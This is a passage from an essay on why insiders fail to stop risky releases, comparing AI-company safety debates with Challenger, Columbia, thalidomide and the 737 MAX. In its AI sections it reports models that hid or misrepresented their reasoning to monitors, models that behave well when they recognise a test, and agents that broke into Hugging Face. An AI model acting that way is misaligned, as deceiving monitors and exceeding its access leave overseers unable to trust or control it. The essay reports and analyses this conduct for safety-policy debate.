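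Some staff at OpenAI did speak up, and it worked for a time. The first draft of the Preparedness Framework did not say whether the company would release a model it had rated Critical. William Saunders, who worked there for three years, and several colleagues argued for a promise not to release High or Critical models unless OpenAI could reduce the risk, and the company agreed. His *Principles for the AGI Race* gives OpenAI some credit for this, but he later felt ignored and resigned. Many, perhaps all, of those who had spoken against releasing Critical models also left.

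Their departures show a weakness in relying on informed insiders to object. Such insiders are often the first to do so, and engineers objected before the fatal launch of the Space Shuttle Challenger. But employees who resign in protest can no longer bring their knowledge or objections to the company's decision. Those who stay may, on average, be less worried or less willing to argue. Saunders also thinks people who have worked hard to build something and make it safe can't be trusted to think critically about its dangers, and wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in the decision.

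OpenAI's employees had good reason to fear speaking up. Until 2024 the company asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised it. It backed down after the agreements became public. In June 2024, thirteen people, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They accused AI companies of retaliating against people who raised safety concerns, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. Legal protection for whistleblowers would reduce this fear, but it wouldn't get an employee to speak up if they assume a colleague has already complained.

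The warnings became more frequent in 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first". If Coxon is right, Anthropic understood the danger better than OpenAI and still acted irresponsibly.

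Two of Anthropic's research leaders partly agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment work, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that developers carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Both men were informed and concerned about the danger, and both still worked at Anthropic.

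On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported the views of more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer thought such models were safe to release, though some believed the problems could be fixed. Staff also feared that executives would put profits before safety.

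OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed training one recent model to improve security. The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people can't show how common these views are in companies with thousands of employees. Neither company had released the models in question, so the fear about profits was a prediction. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra two months earlier is some evidence against that prediction.

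Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, but Marks had written that employees are more concerned the more senior they are. Both could be right, because senior people may worry a great deal about superintelligence and still know less than their researchers about the latest test results, especially if each researcher expects another to report them.

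### "It's happening anyway"

Coxon urged researchers not to use "it's happening anyway" as a reason to keep their heads down. That reason is partly a claim about what would happen if a model were withheld, so the formula for the release threshold applies to it. With a benefit of 1 and a harm of 99, society's threshold is 1% if withholding the model prevents the harm altogether. If there is a 9% chance that rivals would cause the same harm anyway, the threshold rises to (1 + 0.09 × 99)/100, or about 9.9%. An employee who put the risk of a release at 9.5% would then support it, but would oppose it if the company had no rivals.

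The argument depends almost entirely on the 9% estimate, which is very hard to check. People who want to keep their jobs also have a motive to believe it. Sometimes, though, facts support it. Within hours after the US Defense Department cut back its use of Anthropic's Claude in a dispute over the company's safety limits, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

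Employees responded to that dispute by trying to change what each company could expect of the others. Hundreds of staff at Google and OpenAI argued in an open letter that the government was trying to divide the companies. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the letter's claim that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". If so, people at rival companies might feel less resigned if they learned that they share the same limits.

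In July, employees of several leading companies signed a broader statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Even so, nearly a quarter of the early signatories (267 of 1,134) were anonymous in a copy of the signatures from 28 July, which akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement made the concern common knowledge, but it did not commit anyone to stop, and a month later OpenAI started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

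Executives also give positive reasons for continuing. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) lists medical breakthroughs, faster science and the fear that China would overtake the United States. Executives who give these reasons are judging that the benefits are worth the risk, and that judgement may be sincere and still biased. Spiekermann describes an experiment by Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez in which one player could split $10 equally with another, keep $8, or let a coin toss decide between those two splits. Among the players making the offer, who could only gain from the toss, 81% thought it fair. They guessed that 76% of the receiving players would agree, but only 51% did. AI company executives could likewise overestimate how much risk the public is willing to bear.

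### What turns knowledge into action

An incident seems to have influenced the companies more than years of warnings did. METR had argued in January 2025 that unreleased models could endanger the public, but OpenAI paused training only after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A source in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) thought the breach had begun a wider change of attitude at the companies. This fits the finding that people are more willing to act once an emergency is unmistakable. But somebody has to suffer the incident first, and learning from it would come too late if the first serious incident were a catastrophe.

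People can also act without an incident. The lone student in Darley and Latané's experiment knew no more about the seizure than the others did, but had nobody else to rely on. An AI company could create the same situation by naming one person who must answer for a particular danger and making sure that person sees the worst test results. In its posts on Astra, OpenAI did not name anyone who approved the release.

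Appeals to conscience may work less well. Vu, who studies wilful ignorance, warns that moralising can threaten people's self-image and so give them a reason to look away. Vu suggests making the ethical choice the default instead. For an AI model, the default could be to withhold it until someone signs a statement that the remaining risk is acceptable. An employee who hesitated, like the students who sat trembling beside the intercom, would then delay a release instead of letting it go ahead.

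## What did the Space Shuttle launch decisions show?

On the evening of 27 January 1986, the engineers who best understood the Space Shuttle Challenger's booster rockets argued against launching it in the cold, and their managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, led by former secretary of state William Rogers, questioned almost everyone who had taken part in the decision. Their testimony shows, almost hour by hour, what the insiders knew and what they did about it.

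### A seal that stiffened in the cold

Each shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, built them in Utah for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for them. Workers at the launch site put each booster together from sections, and two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint. The pressure at ignition bent the metal parts of the joint slightly apart, so the O-rings had to spring outwards within a fraction of a second to keep the hot gas in.

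Rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold. In Thiokol's tests in early 1985, an O-ring stayed in contact with the metal at 100°F (38°C), lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F (24°C), and still hadn't closed the gap after ten minutes at 50°F (10°C). NASA had officially recognised in December 1982 that it couldn't rely on the second ring and that a leak could destroy the shuttle, but the commission found that most later paperwork still described the joint as having a backup.

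### The evening of 27 January

Forecasters expected the temperature at the Florida launch site to fall to about 22°F (−6°C) overnight. The coldest launch so far had been a year earlier, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C). After that launch, engineers found jet-black soot behind the first ring, from the worst leak they had seen in those joints.

At 8:45 pm, Thiokol's staff in Utah joined a conference call with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, explained why cold rubber might seal too late. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, then recommended against launching below 53°F.

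NASA's managers objected. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, thought Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, was "appalled" by the recommendation but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Somebody pointed out that a joint had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger when they asked him to.

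Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, its most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, tried again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision among themselves. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching.

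At about 11 pm Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended a launch. It now argued that the evidence on temperature was inconclusive, that the first ring could survive three times the worst damage seen so far, and that the second would seal if the first did not. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

Lund explained to the commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. He said that the managers found themselves trying to prove that evening that the booster would fail, and they couldn't. If a launch goes ahead unless someone proves that the booster will fail, every gap in the evidence counts in favour of launching.

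Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, kept arguing for a delay until NASA's managers told him it was not his concern. Mulloy then phoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. At 5 am, Marshall's director heard only that some people at Thiokol had raised a concern and that it had been resolved. Aldrich, the launch director and two other senior officials testified that they had known nothing of Thiokol's objections. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the people who made the final decision would have launched if they had known all the facts.

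So "the builders" argued both for and against launching in one evening. The engineers who knew the joint best were right, and the officials with the most authority knew the least about it.

### From 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000

The insiders also disagreed about the risk of the shuttle as a whole. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ran from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the lowest. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could expect to lose only one shuttle in almost 300 years of daily launches.

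Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would fail on a given flight:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA's managers | 1 in 100,000 |

Rocketdyne's engineers presumably knew the engines better than anyone, yet their estimate of the risk was about 33 times lower than that of Marshall's engineers. The independent engineer may have overestimated the risk. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before it retired the fleet in 2011 and never lost one to a main engine. If the true risk had been 1.5% per flight, the chance of that record would have been only about one in eight, although NASA also improved the engines along the way. The record of the shuttle as a whole is much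 stronger evidence against the managers' estimate, since NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

The managers could have estimated the risk from the record of earlier rockets, an approach Kahneman and Lovallo call the outside view. The officer responsible for public safety at the launch range had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that great care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets had carried no crew. With people on board, they wrote, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

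### The flights without damage

When people on the call discussed temperature, they compared only the flights on which O-rings had suffered damage. Those flights were spread between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern, so the leak at 75°F seemed to undermine Boisjoly's argument. They left out the flights without damage, which the commission later put back:

| Temperature of the joint | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage in the booster joints |
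|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would have been 7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21, or about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because someone looking for a pattern afterwards can choose where to draw the line between warm and cold.

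A change in leak testing can't explain the pattern on its own. From February 1984 technicians tested these joints at a higher pressure, which could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and all four cold flights came after this change. But 11 warmer flights in the commission's flight-by-flight list had the same high-pressure test, and only two of them had damage in these joints.

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley fitted a curve to the earlier flights, including those without damage. They estimated at least a 13% chance that a joint would fail catastrophically at 31°F (−1°C), the temperature at launch. Waiting for 60°F (16°C) would have cut this to about 2%. On those figures, a delay was worthwhile unless it cost more than 11% of what the disaster did, and a few days' wait must have cost far less than that.

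The 13% estimate is uncertain because 31°F was 22 degrees colder than any previous flight, and because the statisticians already knew that temperature had mattered. Still, making the simple count in the table took no knowledge of rockets. Thiokol and NASA had all the numbers, but neither had put them together. The head of reliability at Marshall told the commission that when they were assembled, "the data just jumps off the page at you". An outsider with the records could have assembled them, but might never have thought of temperature without Boisjoly, who had inspected the blackened grease.

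### Did the managers knowingly gamble?

One explanation of the launch is that managers understood the warning and overrode it to keep to the schedule. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". Nine flights in 1985 had already strained NASA's resources, the commission found, and the agency planned to reach 24 a year by 1990. The House Committee on Science and Technology blamed the same target for creating pressure.

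Feynman had compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is little evidence that the next will be safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years on the records, disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she replied that nobody was playing Russian roulette and that the decisions looked normal to the people who made them. She called this the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because earlier ones did no harm.

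Decisions about the shuttle's O-rings followed a cycle. Engineers noticed damage that the design hadn't predicted, reviewed it with calculations and tests, and concluded that there was enough margin to fly. Managers accepted that conclusion. If the next flight returned safely, the accepted damage became the new baseline, and engineers compared later damage with it instead of with the designers' original expectation that no hot gas would touch the O-rings.

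| Flight | Signal | Why NASA kept flying |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring | Thiokol blamed holes in the putty, and nobody raised the damage at the next flight's review |
| February 1984 | Damage in two joints | Thiokol calculated a worst case of 0.090 inches, and a test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | Gas passed the first ring in four joints and heated a second ring in one of them | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
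| April 1985 | A ring in the nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches | Marshall blamed a weak leak test and raised the pressure |

The damage in April 1985 was nearly twice the supposed worst case. This should have cast doubt on how that limit was calculated, as Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy at a hearing. Mulloy had responded to the damage by placing a formal constraint on further launches, which he then waived for six flights in a row and again for Challenger's last. By then Marshall no longer classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so its staff didn't enter it in the system that would have brought it to Aldrich's attention, and the warning signs were harder for anyone higher up to see.

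Feynman found that NASA's standards for the engines had also gradually loosened. The US aviation regulator counted any crack in a turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a broken blade.

Several facts favour Vaughan's explanation. Hardy refused to launch against Thiokol's advice, which would be odd if he were determined to override it. Mulloy based his argument on test results, including one in which a ring sealed at 30°F in a laboratory rig. The engineers had also taken part in the cycle. Boisjoly had been comfortable with flying in ordinary temperatures. In December 1985 another Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, recommended closing the O-ring problem in the tracking system while his team was still trying to fix it. He told the commission he did so because he was asked to.

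But Vaughan's cycle explains the years before the launch better than it explains that evening. NASA habitually accepted whatever lay within its experience, but no shuttle had flown with joints anywhere near 31°F, so Challenger should have waited even by that relaxed standard. Schedule pressure probably helped the managers to see an inconclusive warning as a reason to go ahead, much as Moore's agents came to believe the estimates that suited their clients. *Power to Explore*, Marshall's official history, summarizes the commission's view that managers "had known (or should have known)" about the hazard, and the two explanations differ on whether they knew or only should have known.

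Penalties could deter a manager who knowingly takes too much risk, but if the manager sincerely believes the safety margin is adequate, someone else needs to keep checking the results against the original standard.

A separate group at NASA tested the shuttle's flight software as if it were a sceptical customer, and treated every error it found as serious. It had found only about six errors in all the shuttle's programming. Feynman saw no sign that its standards were slipping, although managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests. The safety staff responsible for the boosters were much weaker. They reported to the director at Marshall who oversaw the development of the hardware they were checking, and nobody thought to invite them to the call on 27 January.

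### Did NASA learn from Challenger?

NASA grounded the shuttles for more than two and a half years and had the joint redesigned. The joint never failed again. From 1988 NASA also let an outside engineer, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, study the risk from the shuttle's heat-shield tiles, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). But in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk*, Boisjoly complained that neither organisation had properly reconsidered how it assessed risk.

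The next 87 flights came back safely. Then, during the launch of the shuttle Columbia on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere 16 days later, hot gas got in through the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing another seven people.

NASA's design rules did not allow debris to hit the shuttle. Yet according to the 2003 report of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, foam had come off on most of the earlier flights for which NASA had usable pictures. Managers had come to regard the damage as something to repair between flights. About three months before the Columbia accident, a large piece of foam struck a booster. Managers did not class that strike as an anomaly, so nobody had to resolve the problem before the next launch.

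While Columbia was in orbit, engineers assessing the foam strike asked through informal channels for military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing. Managers turned the requests down because they could find no official requirement for the pictures. They also doubted that foam could do serious harm and thought the crew could not repair such damage anyway. The board later concluded that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but possible. Once again the engineers had to prove that there was a danger, this time without the photographs that might have proved it. The managers resemble the players in Kuang, Dana and Weber's experiment who did not click the button, although the managers probably expected the pictures to show nothing.

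The board found that NASA's safety staff still depended on funding from the programme they were meant to check. It called for an independent technical authority with control over safety requirements and waivers, and no responsibility for schedules or costs. Under such a system, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint.

NASA had therefore learned about O-rings but not much about how it came to accept damage it did not understand. The board's report is less independent support for Vaughan's theory than it seems, because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter comparing the Challenger and Columbia accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume. In the same volume, Vaughan warned that budget and schedule pressures remained.

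### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Investigators rarely reconstruct the decisions behind successful launches, so both cases come from a biased sample. Hardy testified that the argument over the O-rings was much like those before many earlier flights. On the morning of the Challenger launch, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, also warned NASA that it could not assure a safe flight because of ice on the launch pad. NASA launched anyway, and the commission found that the ice played no part in the accident.

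Suppose engineers object strongly before 20 of 200 launches, and one of those 20 ends in disaster. Someone who studies only the disaster will conclude that managers should always listen to engineers, without seeing that this would have delayed 19 safe launches to prevent one fatal one. Those delays would still be justified for the shuttle, where a delay does little harm compared with the loss of seven lives, but similar delays might not be justified for every AI release. Nobody seems to have counted how often objections like Boisjoly's were mistaken.

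Challenger also complicates the case for giving the decision to an outsider. Thiokol built the booster and at first advised against flying it, but its customer, NASA, pressed for a launch. NASA had the expertise and authority to check Thiokol's work, but it wanted the flight. A government in a hurry to use a new AI model might similarly want it released.

In some ways an AI company has a harder job than NASA did. Engineers could measure a burned O-ring to a thousandth of an inch and compare it with the record of 24 flights of much the same design. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a model may behave well because it recognises a test, so a company could find it harder to notice its standards slipping. But a solid-fuel booster can't be shut down once it is lit, while a company can release a model in stages and withdraw it if it hasn't published the weights.

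Before UK AISI's exercise went wrong in July 2026, evaluators had come to treat open internet access as a normal part of testing hacking agents, which fits Vaughan's cycle quite well. But when OpenAI restricted its work on GPT-6 Astra in August, it treated uncertainty as a reason not to go ahead, whereas NASA and Thiokol's managers had done the opposite on 27 January 1986.

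## Have outside approvers, or scientists restraining themselves, done better?

NASA wanted Challenger to fly and also judged whether it was safe, so nobody independent had to approve the launch. American law requires a government agency, separate from the seller, to approve new medicines and airliners. The Food and Drug Administration kept thalidomide off the American market in the 1960s, but the Federal Aviation Administration approved the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months. Scientists have sometimes stopped to ask whether their own work was too dangerous to continue, as physicists studying the atomic bomb did in 1942 and biologists studying recombinant DNA did in 1974.

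### Thalidomide and the burden of proof

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, to let it sell the sedative thalidomide. The German firm Grünenthal had developed the drug, which was already available in dozens of countries, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. West Germans were taking a million doses a day, and Merrell expected similar success in the US, the world's most lucrative drug market, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

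The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had just joined the FDA. Only seven full-time and four part-time staff reviewed all the country's new drug applications, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). They had 60 days for each one. If the FDA raised no objection in that time, the company could start selling the drug.

Kelsey knew much less about thalidomide than its makers did. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* reports that in 1956 a Grünenthal employee took samples home to his pregnant wife, and their daughter was born without ears. Kelsey, it adds, had no idea what was happening in Europe. At first she didn't think the drug was unsafe. But the law required Merrell to show that it was safe, so she only had to judge whether the company had done so. That is much easier than working out what a new drug does to the body, and Merrell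 had made it easier still by relying on testimonials instead of clinical data.

Kelsey asked for better evidence, then rejected a second set of studies as flawed. Each time she found the application incomplete, the 60 days began again. Merrell's representative complained about the delay. She understood his frustration, but WETA quotes her as saying that "the responsibility for releasing a drug is ours, not theirs".

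In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the British Medical Journal about patients who had developed a painful tingling in their arms and feet after taking thalidomide for a long time. Merrell had never mentioned this side effect and later claimed not to have known about it, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. Kelsey asked for more information, and in May she also asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, since something that damaged an adult's nerves might harm a fetus. Merrell's staff kept phoning her and complained to her superiors.

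That November, a German paediatrician publicly linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Grünenthal withdrew it. Merrell dropped its American application in March 1962. About 10,000 affected children were born worldwide, but the FDA counted 17 in the United States.

Kelsey could require the manufacturer to prove that its drug was safe, whereas Thiokol's managers felt, on the night before the Challenger launch, that they had to prove the booster would fail. An outsider needs less knowledge to demand proof than to supply it.

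She was also lucky. Her objections delayed approval, but the decisive evidence came from children harmed in countries that had already released the drug. If Merrell had produced competent, ordinary clinical studies in the spring of 1961, the studies might well have missed the effect on pregnancy, and she might have had to approve the drug. A regulator reviewing an unreleased AI model can't count on evidence from earlier use, although a staged release might provide some.

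The FDA's refusal did not keep thalidomide out of the country entirely. Companies could give doctors experimental drugs without approval, and Merrell had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors this way. Some of the 17 children were born to women who had taken these tablets. An approval rule for AI would have the same gap if it covered public release but let a company give an unapproved model to thousands of selected customers.

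An outside approver was evidently not enough to protect Canadians from thalidomide. Canada's regulator also reviewed new drugs, but it let Merrell sell the drug from April 1961, and more than 100 affected children were born there.

### The cost of waiting for proof

After the thalidomide disaster, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. It also ended the rule that applications were approved automatically after 60 days. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the number of new drugs reaching the American market had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16, mostly because of the law. He also estimated that patients had lost more from missing good drugs than they had gained from avoiding bad ones. New drugs also became scarcer in Britain in the 1960s, so the law probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

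Approvals later became faster, after Congress let the FDA in 1992 charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to medicines had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs approved in this period, which companies later withdrew as unsafe, had led to the loss of no more than about 56,000 years of life, two-fifths of the lowest estimate of the benefit.

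Their result supports quick reviews more than weak ones, because the FDA got faster by hiring people and still required evidence. But the hiring also made the FDA depend on the industry for much of its budget, a mild version of the problem Gujarat's pollution auditors had.

Caution does much more harm with some drugs than with others. Americans could take other sleeping pills while they waited for thalidomide, whereas a year's delay to an effective heart drug could kill thousands of people. Regulators may judge this trade-off badly, because everyone can see the victims of a drug they approved, while nobody can identify most of the patients who died waiting. In the delegation model, such a regulator would be an outsider with their own bias, towards allowing too little. The same could happen with AI. An official who delays a model that would have helped doctors diagnose patients is unlikely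 to hear from the people it would have saved.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX won approval

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new airliner before American airlines can fly it. For more than 50 years it has let some of the manufacturers' employees do part of the checking. At Boeing these employees were called authorised representatives, and they acted for the FAA while remaining on Boeing's payroll.

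The FAA lets manufacturers approve certification work on their own planes because its staff is limited and their engineers know the aircraft best. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of this work on their planes. Only one passenger died in an accident on an American airline between 2010 and 2018, so anyone judging delegation by its results in 2018 could reasonably have called it a success.

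The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure then spent 18 months investigating the 737 MAX and published their findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Republicans called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That is a reason for some caution about the report's interpretations, but much of its evidence consists of Boeing's and the FAA's own documents.

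In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the plane, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS could push it down repeatedly while the pilots tried to pull it up.

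In March 2016, after flight tests, Boeing gave MCAS more power over the plane at low speeds. It did not repeat its earlier analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Within hours of approving the change, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't learn about the redesign until after the first crash. AI companies run a similar risk if they evaluate a model, train it further and then release it based on the earlier results.

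People inside Boeing had seen the danger. In a 2012 simulator session, one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the outcome "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew about this test, but the committee's staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and the rules did not require them to. In 2016 an authorised representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation. Colleagues dismissed these concerns, which never reached the FAA.

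Boeing also had a strong financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. Across Southwest's orders and options, this could have cost Boeing almost $400 million. In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training. An authorised representative agreed to the plan.

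In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives, and more than 520 took part. Of those who responded, 39% felt they had experienced "undue pressure", most of them more than once, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show how often the pressure changed a decision. The 61% who reported no undue pressure weren't necessarily impartial, since bias can go unnoticed, as it did among Moore's agents.

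Even the executive who approved the redesign, MAX chief project engineer Michael Teal, told investigators he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had struggled with it. So the knowledge that justified delegating to Boeing was spread among engineers who did not make the decision, as it had been at Thiokol.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reached a similar view of the FAA in a February 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the FAA and Boeing had followed the established procedures, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. An approver that does not fully understand the builder's safety assessments adds little to the builder's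 own judgement, though its certificate may still reassure passengers.

### An estimate of 15 more crashes

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond, and Boeing began to redesign the software.

In December the FAA estimated that, without a repair to MCAS, there would be more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the repair, which the FAA expected by July 2019. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people.

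The estimate of 15 crashes covered a future fleet of 4,800 planes over about 30 years, so the decision was easier to defend than that number alone suggests. If every plane flew for the full 30 years, that would be one crash for every 9,600 years of flying by a single plane. About 400 planes flying for the seven months until July would add up to about 233 years of flying, so the chance of a crash in that time would be about 2.4%. That is very high by the standards of modern aviation, but grounding the fleet would have cost billions of dollars, and an official who trusted the estimate could have made a case for waiting.

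The estimate itself was the weaker part because it assumed that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly if MCAS activated by mistake. Two Lion Air crews had already faced the fault in the same plane on consecutive days. The first recovered after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening, and the second crashed. If the failure rate were 1%, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts would be about 2%. That figure overstates the evidence against the 1% assumption a little, because the FAA examined the fault only after a crew had failed, and pilots had since received the reminder. But with a 20% failure rate, the chance of another crash before July would have been nearly 40%.

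The committee's staff found no sign that Boeing had passed on the relevant evidence from the ten-second simulator test. The FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, later told the staff he was not familiar with the details of his agency's estimate.

The FAA justified its decision by saying it lacked the data to ground the plane. Like NASA before the Challenger launch, it put the burden of proof on those who wanted to stop. Regulators in China, the European Union and Canada knew less about the MAX than the FAA did but were more willing to act without proof, and they grounded it before the FAA did on 13 March.

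### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists in Berkeley, California, to work out how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, raised the possibility that the heat of the explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. If the fusion released enough energy to fuse more nitrogen, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth.

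Oppenheimer took the problem seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, who oversaw the research. Hans Bethe, another physicist, looked through Teller's calculations and found unjustified assumptions. "I didn't believe it from the first minute", Bethe recalled in a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

For the fire to spread, fusion would have to heat the air faster than the air lost energy through radiation. Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, calculated that the losses would always be greater, even at temperatures well above those a fission bomb could produce. Their report is dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, but the physicists had worked through the main argument before the test. The three concluded there was no reason to expect the atmosphere to burn, but they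 still wanted more work done because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

After interviewing Compton for a 1959 article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. She wrote that the calculated chance was slightly lower. By the formula for the release threshold, this figure implies that destroying humanity would be about 333,000 times as bad as a successful bomb would be good. About 2.3 billion people were alive during the project, so if only their lives counted, Compton would have valued the bomb at about 7,000 lives. That is a cautious threshold for someone who expected the bomb to help end a war that was killing millions, but it looks much less cautious if future generations count too.

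The story may not be accurate. The 1946 report contains no such probability, and Bethe maintained that the physics ruled the disaster out. In a memoir published three years before Buck's article, Compton described a stricter rule, which required the physicists to conclude firmly that the bomb could not explode the air or the sea.

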